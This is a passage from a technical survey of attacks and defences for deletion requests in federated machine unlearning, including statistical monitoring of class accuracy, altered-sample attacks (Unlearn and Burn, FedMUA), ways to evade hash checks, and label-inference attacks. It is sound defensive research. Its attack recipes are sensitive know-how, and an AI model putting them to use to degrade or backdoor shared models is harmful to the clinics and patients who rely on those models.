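The classes most at risk are often the hardest to test. The specialist clinic's deletion is easy to detect because a fall from 30 to 10 correct out of 40 is more than five standard errors. A fall from 30 to 24 is only about 1.5 standard errors, but a loss of 15 percentage points could matter a great deal for a cancer. If the clinic also withdraws 36 of the 40 test images, no result on the remaining four could be significant. In a system with 100 classes, McNemar's test can't flag a class unless the old model got at least 12 of that class's test images right.

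The best solution is to collect more test images of rare classes before any dispute arises. Until then, an operator should not treat "no significant fall" as "no harm". The policies in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) instead require evidence that an update is not worse than the reference model by more than a chosen margin.

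For example, suppose the margin is 5 points. A class with 100 test images loses two correct predictions and gains two, while a class with 40 loses one and gains one. The estimated change is zero for both, but the largest plausible fall (at 95% confidence) is about 3.3 points for the first class, which passes, and 5.8 for the second, which fails. The server may still have to carry out the deletion, but it can record the failed class as unverified and warn the people who rely on it.

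### When the server can't run the test itself

Some servers have a test set but no training data. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial service of this kind, which hosts a model for its developer, monitors its performance and carries out deletions. The service could compare each class's accuracy before and after each request, but it would need the developer's help to retrain after random deletions.

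A server without labels can still run both models on the same unlabelled images and compare how often each predicts a class. Suppose the old model labels 100 of 10,000 images as the cancer and the new one labels only 40. If 65 images lost the label and five gained it, McNemar's test puts the drop at 7.2 standard errors. This is strong evidence that the new model predicts the class less often, but it doesn't show how many of the lost labels were correct.

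The clients do have labelled data, so the server could ask them to run the test. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to detect backdoors. In each training round, the server sends the new model and a series of recently accepted ones to ten random clients. Each client uses its own data to measure how often each model misses each class and how often it wrongly predicts that class. If the change in these errors from the last model to the new one looks unusual compared with earlier changes, the client votes to reject the new model.

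On CIFAR-10, with a history of about 20 models, voting by clients wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest models, while testing by the server alone wrongly rejected 11% to 19%. Both methods caught every attack in this test. When the attacker adapted its model to evade the checks, the clients missed up to 11% of attacks and the server missed up to 33%. A longer history improved detection on a set of handwritten characters, where every attack got through with a history of 10 models and none did with 20.

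Checking how often the model wrongly predicts a class is useful against deletion attacks because a client can do it without any images of that class. A clinic that has never treated the cancer can still check whether the new model raises fewer false alarms for it on the clinic's own images. Because a deletion differs from an ordinary training round, the history used for comparison should consist of earlier retrainings or random-deletion controls. The client that requested the deletion shouldn't have a vote.

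Clients may also lie, either to hide an attack or to block someone else's deletion. To keep lies from deciding the vote, rejection must require more votes than there are liars, but no more than there are honest clients able to detect the harm. With ten voters, three of them liars, any threshold from four to seven works if all seven honest clients can judge the model. If only two of them have enough relevant images, no threshold works. This is a serious weakness when the attacker held most of the class's images, because few other clients may have any.

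### Slow deletion over many rounds

A client can split a large deletion into small requests. The specialist clinic could delete 36 cancer images at a time over ten rounds. Cianfarani and Cohen note in one of their proofs that a model retrained after a series of requests depends only on the total set deleted, so the clinic would do the same damage as with a single request for 360 images. If the server compares each new model only with the last one, each drop in the class's accuracy may be too small to flag.

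Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep, a gradual decline through a series of products that are each "not much worse" than the last. Feng and colleagues simulated it for medical software, with a margin of 5 points. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between sensitivity (the share of real cases detected) and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared). Comparing each update with the last approved model let both measures decline substantially.

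A fixed baseline prevents this. The server keeps the class accuracies from before the first request and compares every later model with them, so it can detect the total effect of many small falls. But a baseline can become too easy to meet. If new data raise a class from 70% to 90% and deletions then bring it back to 70%, the model still matches the baseline. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, models improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered, and the fixed-baseline policy performed about as badly as approving every update. They solve this by comparing each update with every model approved so far. A deletion server could more simply raise a class's baseline whenever an improvement is clearly real.

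Even with a good baseline, a small permanent fall may never pass the threshold in any one comparison. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence across rounds. Let $A_0$ be the baseline accuracy of the class and $A_t$ its accuracy after round $t$. Starting from $C_0 = 0$, the server calculates

$$C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + (A_0 - A_t) - k\big)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary variation from building up. A common choice is half a standard deviation.

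In this example, a class has a baseline accuracy of 90% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, so $k$ is 1.25. We set $h$ to 20 points, or eight standard deviations. The client lowers the class's accuracy by one point in each of six rounds and then stops. The table leaves out random variation.

| Round | Class accuracy | Fall since last round | Fall since baseline | Cumulative sum |
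|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 87% | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 86% | 1 | 4 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 85% | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 84% | 1 | 6 | 13.75 |
| 7 | 84% | 0 | 6 | 18.5 |
| 8 | 84% | 0 | 6 | 23.25 |

Comparing each model with the previous one detects nothing. Neither does a single comparison with the baseline, because a class's accuracy would have to fall about 8.7 points to pass the threshold for 100 classes. The cumulative sum raises an alarm in round 8. The last two rounds could come from other clients' requests, or the server could retrain twice more with new seeds.

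With these settings, and normally distributed variation, a false alarm should occur about once in 19,000 retrainings for one class, or once in 190 for 100 classes. These rates assume an accurate baseline. If the server sets it 2 points too high because of one lucky run, the sum will climb even when nobody has deleted anything. The baseline should therefore be an average over many seeds.

Approximate unlearning creates a similar problem, because repeated updates can lower a model's accuracy even when every request is honest. *AMUN* (2025) describes an approximate method that can work without the remaining training data. Without that data, the method lowered test accuracy as requests accumulated, because each update trained the model on only a small part of the data. The paper suggests collecting several requests and handling them together. A server that uses such a method could also run a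 parallel series of random deletions and compare each class's accuracy with that baseline instead of a fixed number.

### Harm to a subgroup within a class

A class test can also miss serious harm to one kind of image within the class. In the earlier class of 600 training samples, deleting the two small subgroups lowered class accuracy by an estimated 8.3 points. With 100 test images for the class, that drop is too small to flag in a system with 100 classes. But about 17 of those images belong to the deleted subgroups, and the model now gets roughly half of them wrong.

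If the test set records which scanner or clinic each image came from, the operator can test the subgroup separately. Suppose the old model classified 16 of the subgroup's 17 images correctly, and the retrained model gets only eight of those 16 right and still misses the other image. The exact p-value is 0.008, which is low enough to flag the subgroup if the operator tests no more than six subgroups. Dividing all 100 classes by scanner would create hundreds of tests. With 500 tests, the retrained model would have to misclassify at least 15 of those 16 images for the subgroup to be flagged.

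Results for small subgroups also vary more between training runs. On a set of celebrity photographs, Zhuang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy was up to 3.3 times as large for older people as for the whole dataset. The standard deviation of the rate of missed positives was up to 4.6 times as large for men, whose positive examples made up only 0.8% of the training data.

An operator who doesn't know which subgroup to check can start with the images that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. There are usually few enough to look at individually. If there were eight, and all of them came from a scanner that supplied 17 of the class's 100 test images, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in 7.7 million. The operator would have to correct for the other patterns it looked for, such as age or skin tone, but a result that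 unlikely would still be significant after almost any correction. The method fails if the test set contains no images of the affected subgroup, which is quite possible when the attacker was the only client that had any.

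## Checking the samples named in a deletion request

Before acting on a deletion request, a server can check that the named samples were in the training set, belong to the client making the request, and are unchanged. This blocks requests with fake or altered samples, which can ruin a model if the server uses approximate unlearning. A class-targeted attack still passes the check because the attacker's samples are genuine.

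### Attacks with altered samples

Many approximate methods take the forget set from the client and use it to calculate a change to the model. *Unlearn and Burn* describes how a client can exploit this by altering its images before submitting them. The attacker simulates unlearning on a copy of the model, measures the resulting error on other data, and finds small pixel changes that would raise that error. The attacker then applies those changes and repeats the process. For CIFAR-10, a thousand repetitions took about 72 seconds on one GPU.

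The ICLR 2025 version of *Unlearn and Burn* tested forget sets of 10 to 100 images against unlearning by gradient ascent. Unlearning altered images lowered test accuracy to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, while unlearning the original images left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 87% to 88%. An attacker that could only query the model's loss lowered accuracy to as little as 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet. A client in ordinary federated learning receives the model's parameters, so it could use the first, stronger attack.

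In a class-targeted version of the attack, the attacker maximises the error on one class. On CIFAR-10, the target class lost between 17.1 and 93.6 points of accuracy, while the other classes lost less than 10. With ten equal classes, the target's drop alone would lower overall accuracy by 1.7 to 9.4 points, so an operator would often notice it. But the attacker needs only a few images rather than a large share of the class.

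Even an unlearning method that is exact for genuine samples can fail on altered ones. *Unlearn and Burn* proves this for a simple linear classifier with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. Training adds up the samples to get $h = \sum_i y_i x_i$, and the classifier labels a new sample $x$ by the sign of $\langle h, x\rangle$. To unlearn the forget set $S$, the server subtracts its terms from the sum, which gives exactly the same result as retraining. If the client instead submits $x_i + \delta_i$, the result is

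$$h' = h_{\text{retrain}} - \sum_{i\in S} y_i\,\delta_i.$$

The attacker can choose alterations that all push in the same direction, so altering $m$ samples by a distance $\varepsilon$ each produces an error of length $m\varepsilon$. The correct sum over $n$ remaining samples of length 1 has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, because in a space with many dimensions the samples point in nearly unrelated directions. Slightly more than $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ altered samples can therefore reverse the classifier and make it mislabel all the remaining data. With 10,000 remaining samples and alterations of length 0.5, this takes about 200 altered samples.

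### Harm inside and outside the requested class

Hu and colleagues call the extra damage from altered samples over-unlearning. They compare the model's accuracy after it unlearns the altered samples with its accuracy after it unlearns the originals, both on the samples' own class and on the other classes.

Their more effective method moves each image towards the model's decision boundary, the dividing line between two predicted labels, and stops just short of it. The changes to the images are hard to see. The attacker needs only the probabilities that the model returns for each query. The next table gives results for airplanes in CIFAR-10, where the model had trained on 4,000 images per class.

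| Airplanes unlearned | Images submitted | Accuracy on airplanes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8% | 79.8% |
| 400 | Original | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| 400 | Altered | About 29.5% | 73.5% |
| 2,000 | Original | 70.8% | 78.7% |
| 2,000 | Altered | About 2% | 66.4% |

With 400 images, the alterations lowered airplane accuracy by an extra 52 points. That accounts for 5.2 of the 5.8 points of extra loss in overall accuracy, so nearly all the harm was to the requested class. With 2,000 images, airplanes account for only about 6.9 of the 12.3 points, so the other nine classes lost about 6 points each on average.

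The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. After the model unlearned 2,000 airplane images that Hu and colleagues had moved towards the "cat" side of the boundary, it labelled 378 test airplanes as cats, compared with 5 after it unlearned the original images.

A simpler method mixes each image with one from another class, in the hope that the model will unlearn both. Unlearning 2,000 half-airplane, half-cat images lowered accuracy on cats by 8.1 points more than unlearning the originals did. It had no effect on CIFAR-100 or on STL-10, a smaller set of higher-resolution photographs.

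### How well the checks recognise altered images

A server that can't keep the training images could store a short summary of each and compare it with the submitted image. *Unlearn and Burn* tests four kinds of image hash, compact codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. It also tests LPIPS, a neural network's measure of how similar two images look, and the distance between pixel values.

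The check has to tolerate some differences, because an honest client may have re-saved its image in a compressed format. The researchers simulated this by saving images as JPEGs at three quality levels. Their detection score (AUC) is the chance that an image altered by the attacker is further from its original than an honest JPEG copy is. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the disguised attack, the attacker limited the size of its alterations. The ranges cover the three JPEG quality levels.

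| Check | Score, undisguised | Score, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Average hash | 0.84–0.96 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Perceptual hash | 0.94–0.99 | 0.13–0.43 |
| Difference hash | 0.92–0.99 | 0.07–0.31 |
| Wavelet hash | 0.80–0.93 | 0.18–0.37 |
| LPIPS | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pixel distance | 0.87–1.00 | 0.00 |

The disguise hardly weakened the attack. Accuracy on the remaining training data fell by 84.1 points, compared with 92.8 without it.

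A score of zero means that almost every altered image was closer to its original than any honest copy was. Any threshold loose enough to accept the honest copies would also accept the attacker's images. The server could flag images that are suspiciously close to an original but not identical to it. The attacker could then save its altered images as JPEGs too, which might weaken the attack only partly.

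The weakness comes from tolerating differences between the submitted image and the original. A cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel does, would catch every altered image. But it would also reject legitimate copies changed by compression or transmission, and Hu and colleagues warn that wrongly refusing a valid request could lead to legal penalties. They also worry about privacy, because someone who already has a patient's image could use the stored hashes to find out whether it was in the training set.

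Both problems look manageable in a federation. Clients keep their own data, so they can register a hash of each sample before training and later name the hash instead of sending the image. Adding a secret random string to each sample before hashing it would stop outsiders from checking whether images they already have match a registered hash. A registered hash proves that the client had the sample when it registered the hash, but not that the client trained on it.

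Another option is membership inference, which uses the model's behaviour to estimate whether a sample was in its training data. Unusually high confidence on a sample, for example, can suggest that it was. Hu and colleagues consider the method too slow and inaccurate for this purpose, especially for models that perform about as well on new data as on their training data.

If the server has the training images, it can find the stored image closest to the submitted one and unlearn that instead. *Unlearn and Burn* proposes this to keep altered pixels out of the unlearning procedure. The attacker can still choose which valid samples to delete, which remains dangerous with gradient ascent.

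### FedMUA and altered updates

Checking samples doesn't help when the client carries out the unlearning itself and sends the server only a model update. *FedMUA* describes an attack on this kind of system, in which the attacker tries to make the model misclassify a particular sample belonging to another client. In the paper's example, one bank makes a rival's customer appear to have a low credit rating.

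In this attack, the malicious client first uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample affects a prediction, to find which of its own samples most help the model classify the target correctly. It keeps those that share a label, then shifts their features towards the target's, up to a set limit, and unlearns the altered versions. The model loses information about the target as well as the samples.

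With two malicious clients and a malicious request rate of 0.3%, the attack succeeded at least about 80% of the time in most tests. The request rate appears to be the share of a malicious client's own samples, so 0.3% would be seven or eight images if 20 clients split CIFAR-10 evenly. The results in the next table are averages over two federated unlearning methods and four ways of combining updates.

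| Dataset | Success, even split | Success, uneven split | Overall accuracy with an even split, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 91% | 70% | 87.71% → 87.72% |
| MNIST | 84% | 49% | 97.18% → 97.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 84% | 82.29% → 81.50% |

With an even split, ordinary unlearning caused the same mistakes only 1% to 8% of the time. Three of the four ways of combining updates are designed to resist malicious clients, but they made little difference.

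FedMUA is even harder to detect from overall accuracy than a class-targeted attack, because it changes so few predictions. But it would be hard to extend to a whole class. Its success fell by about 45% on average as the number of simultaneous targets rose from one to nine, and lowering accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class by five points means changing 50 predictions. Adding honest clients also weakened the attack by diluting the malicious updates.

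Malicious clients usually sent larger updates than the others in the first training rounds, so in the paper's defence the server flags unusually large updates and multiplies them by a constant, such as 0.5 or 0.1. At 0.1, the attack's average success fell to 35% on Purchase, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10, which was better than two existing defences.

### Genuine samples pass every check

Making these checks more accurate would not help stop a class-targeted attack, because every claim in the request is true. The specialist clinic's 360 cancer images were in the training set, belong to the clinic, have the right labels and match their registered hashes. If the server looks up stored copies, it finds the same images. A perfect membership test would confirm that the model was trained on them.

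Hu and colleagues report a very similar deletion, but only as a baseline for normal unlearning. After the model unlearned 2,000 original airplane images, half of the class, it misclassified 170 of the 878 test airplanes it had previously classified correctly, mostly as ships, birds or trucks. Accuracy on the class fell by about 17 points, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.1.

Some of that loss probably came from the unlearning method, which overwrites the deleted images with random noise. The two-class formula used earlier predicts a fall of only 1 to 10 points when a model is retrained without half of a class's samples. The CIFAR-100 results also suggest that the method harmed other classes. Unlearning half of the apples reduced the number of recognised apples from 71 to 54, which alone would lower overall accuracy by 0.17 points, but overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

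Other attacks also use only valid requests. *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* describes one that needs no poisoned samples and creates a backdoor by unlearning a small subset of the attacker's own data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct almost all the training data. This holds for every unlearning method with a guarantee that perfect retraining would also satisfy.

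*Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for servers that keep running totals of the clients' data. A malicious client can learn about another client's deletion by submitting chosen summaries and watching how the model responds. Ownership checks stop made-up summaries and unauthorised repeats, but an attacker can still learn from valid additions. The paper proposes limiting what the client sees, for example by sending out fewer models or adding noise.

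### Would the size filter catch a class-targeted deletion?

Whether FedMUA's filter would flag the clinic depends on how the federation unlearns. If the clinic runs gradient ascent on its 360 cancer images, it will probably send a large update, because the model has to change a lot to get them wrong. If it continues training on its other images, the update may be small, since the model already fits those well. If everyone retrains from scratch, the clinic sends ordinary training updates, so the filter has no deletion to detect.

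The filter can't distinguish an attacker from an honest clinic, even when the update is large. If the 360 patients had withdrawn their consent, an honest clinic would delete the same images and send the same update. Multiplying that update by 0.1 would limit the damage, but the server would then apply only a tenth of the intended change in that round. It would not have fully honoured a valid request, and the model might still contain much of what it learned from those patients.

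The paper gives no false-alarm rate for honest clients, and its description of the threshold is ambiguous. It names the interquartile range method, which normally flags values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. With many clients and bell-shaped data, that rule would flag about 0.35% of honest updates. But the paper also describes any update above the upper quartile itself as malicious. In a round with 20 clients, five would exceed that threshold even if all 20 were honest.

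Using the filter during retraining could make the attack worse. Clients with an unusual mixture of classes may send unusually large updates, and these clients could hold the remaining samples of the target class. If one clinic has 20 of the 40 remaining cancer images and the server shrinks that clinic's updates to a tenth of their size, the effect is roughly the same as training on 22 cancer images instead of 40.

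*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Liu and Ma, 2025) studies a related problem. The server has found some malicious clients and is trying to remove their influence, but clients that remain in the federation send harmful updates to keep the unlearned model poisoned. The paper's defence, UnlearnGuard, is provably robust against such updates. A class-targeted attack doesn't need harmful updates, so a defence of this kind would have nothing to correct.

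### What changes when the server retrains

Attackers can't exploit altered samples if the server retrains from scratch and uses the request only as a list of records to leave out. The server never calculates an update from the submitted images, so changing their pixels can at most make it fail to find a match and reject the request. The only remaining harm comes from the missing training data.

The check becomes a simple lookup if each sample has an identifier, an owner and a record of whether the owner has already deleted it. In a federation, though, clients retrain on their own data, and the server can't easily see which samples they use. The server can therefore use the lookup to confirm that a request is valid, but not that the client followed it. A client could name 360 mole samples in its request and then leave out 360 cancer samples when it retrains, or leave out the cancer samples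 without making any request.

### Recent work on screening requests

Most recent research on screening deletion requests has had aims other than detecting attacks. *FUNU* (2025) filters requests to save computation. It skips samples that have similar neighbours in the remaining data, because removing them should hardly change the model. This filter would not stop a class-targeted deletion by a client who holds a dominant share of the class's data, because few similar samples would remain.

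The same calculation might be more useful as a warning. A server could measure what fraction of a forget set has no close neighbours left, and look more carefully at requests where that fraction is high. It would probably be high for the clinic, where 360 images are deleted and 40 remain. But an honest withdrawal would trigger the same warning, and a federated server would need the clients' help to compare samples it can't see.

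*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) checks the provider instead of the requester. It compares how the original and unlearned models process the forget set internally, and looks for changes larger than those on similar data that should have been kept. It assumes that the forget set was in the training data. A server that secretly shrank a client's unlearning update might fail this test, but one that retrained without the cancer images should pass.

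For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that users name only the person or thing to remove, without submitting a forget set, and that the provider work out which information to unlearn. The paper cites Arazzi and colleagues' attack as a reason not to rely on auditing submitted samples. That attack worked about equally well after unlearning, whatever proportion of the forget set they had poisoned, so an auditor might have only a few bad samples to find.

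Keeping the user's data out of the unlearning procedure has the same advantage as looking up stored copies of images. But if the model is a classifier, a client entitled to have all its data deleted can still request the deletion of every cancer image it contributed, whether it sends the images or only names them.

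## Working out which class was deleted when the server cannot see the data

A deletion request can pass every check on its samples and still look unusual because the samples all belong to one class. A server that knows the labels can detect this by counting the samples in each class. A federated server often doesn't know the labels, but it may be able to infer the deleted class from how the model changed. Doing so would also reveal to the server what honest clients wanted forgotten.

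### Counting the labels

Suppose a client holds 2,000 images, 200 of them (10%) in one class, and asks the server to delete 200 images. If the client had picked them without regard to class, about 20 would come from that class. In general, if a client deletes $u$ of its $M$ samples and a class makes up a fraction $q$ of its data, about $uq$ of the deletions should come from the class, with a standard deviation of

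$$\sqrt{u\,q\,(1-q)\,\frac{M-u}{M-1}}.$$

The standard deviation here is about 4 images. If all 200 deletions come from the class, the count is about 45 standard deviations above the expected count, and the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in $10^{200}$.

Much smaller requests would stand out too. If the client has ten equally common classes, four random deletions all come from the same class only about one time in 1,000. But honest requests aren't random. One patient who withdraws consent may have contributed four photographs of the same lesion. Counting patients instead of images would prevent that false alarm, but a clinic that ends a study of a single disease could still cause one.

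The comparison uses the client's own mixture of classes to avoid flagging every specialist, but this also lets specialist attackers through. If 99% of a client's images show the cancer, 200 random deletions would all be cancer images about 13% of the time. If all of its images show the cancer, every deletion would be a cancer image, so an attack would have the same label counts as an honest request of the same size. Specialists are also the clients most likely to hold a dominant share of a class.

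To estimate the harm, the server also needs the number of samples of the class left across the whole federation, which the client's mixture doesn't show. Deleting 200 images removes half of a class of 400 but only 4% of a class of 5,000.

### How a deletion changes the output layer

A federated server may be unable to count the labels in a deletion request, because the request can list only sample hashes or identifiers. The labels still leave traces in the model, mostly in its last layer.

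That layer usually gives class $i$ a score of $w_i\cdot e + b_i$, where $e$ is the list of features the network has extracted from the image, $w_i$ is a set of weights and $b_i$ is a constant called the bias. The model then converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, derive the effect of one training sample of true class $c$ on the biases:

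$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=c].$$

This gradient is negative only for the true class, so a training step raises that class's bias and lowers all the others. If the output layer has no biases, its weights reveal the label in much the same way, according to *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024).

Averaging over a batch of samples gives a way to count labels. *GDBR* (2024) estimates the number of samples of class $i$ in a batch of $B$ as

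$$n_i = B\,(\bar p_i - g_i),$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the average probability the model gives the class and $g_i$ is the average bias gradient. For example, if a batch of 100 images has an average cancer probability of 0.10 and a gradient of −0.25, it contains 35 cancer images. The formula describes a single training step. Clients in ordinary federated learning take many steps before they report, so the server can only estimate the gradient.

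When a client deletes a sample, the sample no longer affects the biases. Suppose the original model gave a deleted cancer image a probability of 0.7 for cancer, 0.2 for mole and 0.1 for other lesions. In training, that image pushed the cancer bias up in proportion to 0.3 and the other two down in proportion to 0.2 and 0.1. If the model had converged and training continues without the image, the cancer bias starts to fall and the others start to rise in the same proportions. When all the deleted samples come from one class, that class's bias therefore moves at first as far as all the others combined.

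The trace can still be hard to read. If the model had given moles nearly all the remaining probability, the mole bias would move almost as far as the cancer bias, and only the direction would distinguish them. The trace is also faint when the model already labels a sample with 99% confidence, at least until further training lowers that confidence.

A model retrained from scratch with different random starting parameters learns different features, so the server can't meaningfully compare its output weights with the original model's one by one. The server can still compare the biases, and it could make the weights easier to compare by starting both trainings from the same parameters.

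### Estimating the client's usual mixture

The server also needs to know which classes the client normally holds. It can estimate this if it receives each client's update separately. *Whispers of Data* (2025) describes the development of attacks that do this, from one that identified a client's most and least common classes to later ones that estimated the proportion of every class. *BACSA* (2024) uses a similar estimate to choose which healthcare clients take part in training.

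Clients with data from only some classes may be the easiest to recognise. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), the server trains simulated clients on similar data, then learns to predict a client's class mixture from its last-layer gradients. The attack worked better when more of the clients had only one class or were missing some classes.

*Reviving Stale Updates* (2025) needs only a client's first two uploads, but its method is designed to find the dominant classes, not exact proportions. That might be enough to recognise a clinic that treats almost only one cancer. It could easily miss the specialist clinic's 360 cancer images in the running example, which make up 7.2% of its data.

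### Privacy attacks that identify the deleted class

Three studies present privacy attacks that infer from a model which classes were deleted. None of them tests whether its method can detect a harmful deletion, so the idea that it could is an inference from their results.

*Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* presents a four-step attack called ULIA, in which the server can see both the requesting client's model and the global model.

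1. Measure how the client's model and the global model changed between the versions before and after unlearning.
2. Estimate the learning rate from the average ratio of the client's changes to the global changes in earlier rounds.
3. Use the two changes and the learning rate to estimate the gradient of the deleted samples.
4. Average the estimate over each class's part of the output layer, and flag any class more than two standard deviations above the mean.

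The third step assumes that no other client's model changes, which isn't true if everyone retrains. The experiments used ten clients and three unlearning methods, none of which was full retraining. The next table gives the success rates when one client deleted samples of a single class.

| Part of the client's data deleted | Split | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Even | 78–84% | 75–79% |
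| 5% | Even | 89–93% | 84–92% |
| 10% | Even | 92–97% | 89–92% |
| 10% | Uneven | 83–89% | 77–84% |

The even-split results for deleting 10% of a client's data are the closest to a class-targeted request, because with ten equal classes, 10% is all the client's data for one class. But with ten clients, each holds only about 10% of the total data for that class, so the deletion would do little harm. In the even-split tests, the server did not know how many classes the client had deleted.

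In the even-split tests, success ranged from 62.3% to 100%. It was 100% whenever every client deleted the chosen classes or a whole client left. The lowest figure came from CIFAR-10 requests that covered three classes and 1% of the client's data. With an uneven split, success ranged from 58.5% to 96.4%.

The results for requests that delete several classes are hard to explain. Success is the number of classes in both the true and inferred sets, divided by the number in either. Among ten classes, at most one can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so under that rule a request covering three classes should score no more than 33%. The paper must have used a different rule for those tests. The single-class results don't have this problem.

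Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, describe a simpler method, part of an attack they call FUIA. It needs only the global model from before and after the deletion. For each class, the server adds up the absolute changes in its output weights to get $v_i$, takes the absolute change in its bias as $b_i$, and calculates

$$S_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

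The server identifies the class with the highest score as the deleted one. If it knows that the request covered $k$ classes, it identifies the top $k$.

Zhou and Zhu tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, using both full retraining and an approximate method based on pruning. The server correctly identified every deleted class in all tests with one, two or three deleted classes, and in 80% of tests with four. In the other 20%, it identified three of the four. This is the best evidence that the trace remains after retraining, but every client had deleted the class. A client that deletes 60% or 90% of a class should leave a weaker trace.

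*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that use only the model from after the deletion. The study covers centralised training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with five unlearning methods, including retraining. An attacker who has some training data trains small classifiers on different classes and compares their output layers with the target model's. An attacker with no data adjusts random noise until the model assigns it to a given class as confidently as possible. That confidence stays low for a forgotten class. An attacker without the model's parameters can adjust the noise by trial and error if the model can be queried for its probabilities.

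Success is the share of classes that the attacker correctly labels "forgotten" or "kept". The table averages over all datasets and unlearning methods, and its last row is a calculation for comparison.

| What the attacker has | One class forgotten | Three classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and some training data | 85–92% | 87–96% |
| Parameters only | 98–99% | 89–91% |
| Queries only | 77–78% | 74–76% |
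| Nothing, and answers "kept" for every class | 90% | 70% |

Zheng and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, which scores 50%. But by their definition, an attacker who ignores the model and always answers "kept" would be right about nine classes out of ten when the model has forgotten one. The query-only attack scores lower than that. The attack that uses the parameters but no data does much better, and it scored almost 100% on retrained models.

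Any of the attacks by Zheng and colleagues could miss a class that has lost only part of its data. After the specialist clinic's deletion, the other clinics still have 40 cancer images, and the model may still label some inputs as cancer with high confidence.

### From a privacy attack to a detector

To use any of these methods as a detector, the server would need to know how often the method raises a false alarm. Zhou and Zhu's scores always add up to 1, so one class will have the highest score even after a random deletion. The server could reuse the 19 random-deletion controls from the accuracy tests and flag the request only if its top score is higher than the top score of every control. This again keeps false alarms to about 5%.

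Inferring the class could also help when accuracy is hard to measure, because the server could then test only that class. The server should choose the class using one retrained model and test it on another, retrained with a different seed. Using the same model for both would produce extra false alarms, because the random variation that shifts a class's output scores may also lower its accuracy.

### What an honest client would lose

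A successful detector would also reveal which class honest clients deleted. *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* gives the example of a patient who asks for their records to be unlearned from a diabetes model shared by several hospitals. A server that infers the label of those records learns the patient's diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues add that a company's deletions could reveal its internal business.

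Someone who compares the models from before and after a deletion can learn more than the label. Zhou and Zhu used them to reconstruct recognisable images when each client held eight images and deleted one. With 256 images per client and full retraining, only one of the four reconstructions they show was clear. Deleting four images at once also made the reconstructions blurrier. Small deletion requests therefore seem to carry the most risk for individual patients, whereas a class-targeted attacker usually has to delete many samples.

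Audits of unlearning involve the same conflict. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) examines systems that give outside auditors differences between gradients as proof of deletion, and finds that the auditors can use these differences to reconstruct the deleted data.

### Secure aggregation and noise

Secure aggregation encrypts the clients' updates so that the server can decode only their sum. This blocks ULIA, which needs the requesting client's own model, and hides the client's usual mixture of classes. But the server still has the global model from before and after the deletion, and Zhou and Zhu's score requires nothing else. If only one client made a request in that period, the server also knows whose data was deleted.

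A server that breaks the rules can recover more. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, it sends each client $u$ a slightly different model, with one layer altered so that the features reaching the output layer no longer depend on the client's images. The server therefore knows this feature vector, $e_u$, in advance. If $g_u$ is the client's bias gradient, the summed gradient of the output weights is

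$$\sum_u g_u\,e_u^{\top}.$$

If no feature vector is a combination of the others, the server can solve this for every $g_u$ and then count each client's labels. The attack recovered labels with 100% accuracy on several datasets, in systems where clients report after a single training step. An operator could hardly use it for auditing, since it defeats the protection clients were promised.

Clients can also obscure their updates by adding random noise or removing the smallest parts of each update. Zhou and Zhu tested the two methods separately. The settings they recommend lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.1% to 76.4% with noise and to 72.3% with removal, a loss that could be worse than the attack. They tested both defences only against image reconstruction, so their results don't show how well either would hide a deleted class.

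Noise should protect one patient better than it hides a large deletion, because the effects of 360 similar deletions add up. In principle, a federation could add enough noise to hide single deletions while leaving a class-targeted deletion visible. The amount of noise would need testing, since noise also makes class accuracy vary more between training runs.

### What other clients can learn

In ordinary federated learning, every client receives the global model before and after a deletion. Any of them could calculate Zhou and Zhu's score and identify the deleted class without the server's help.

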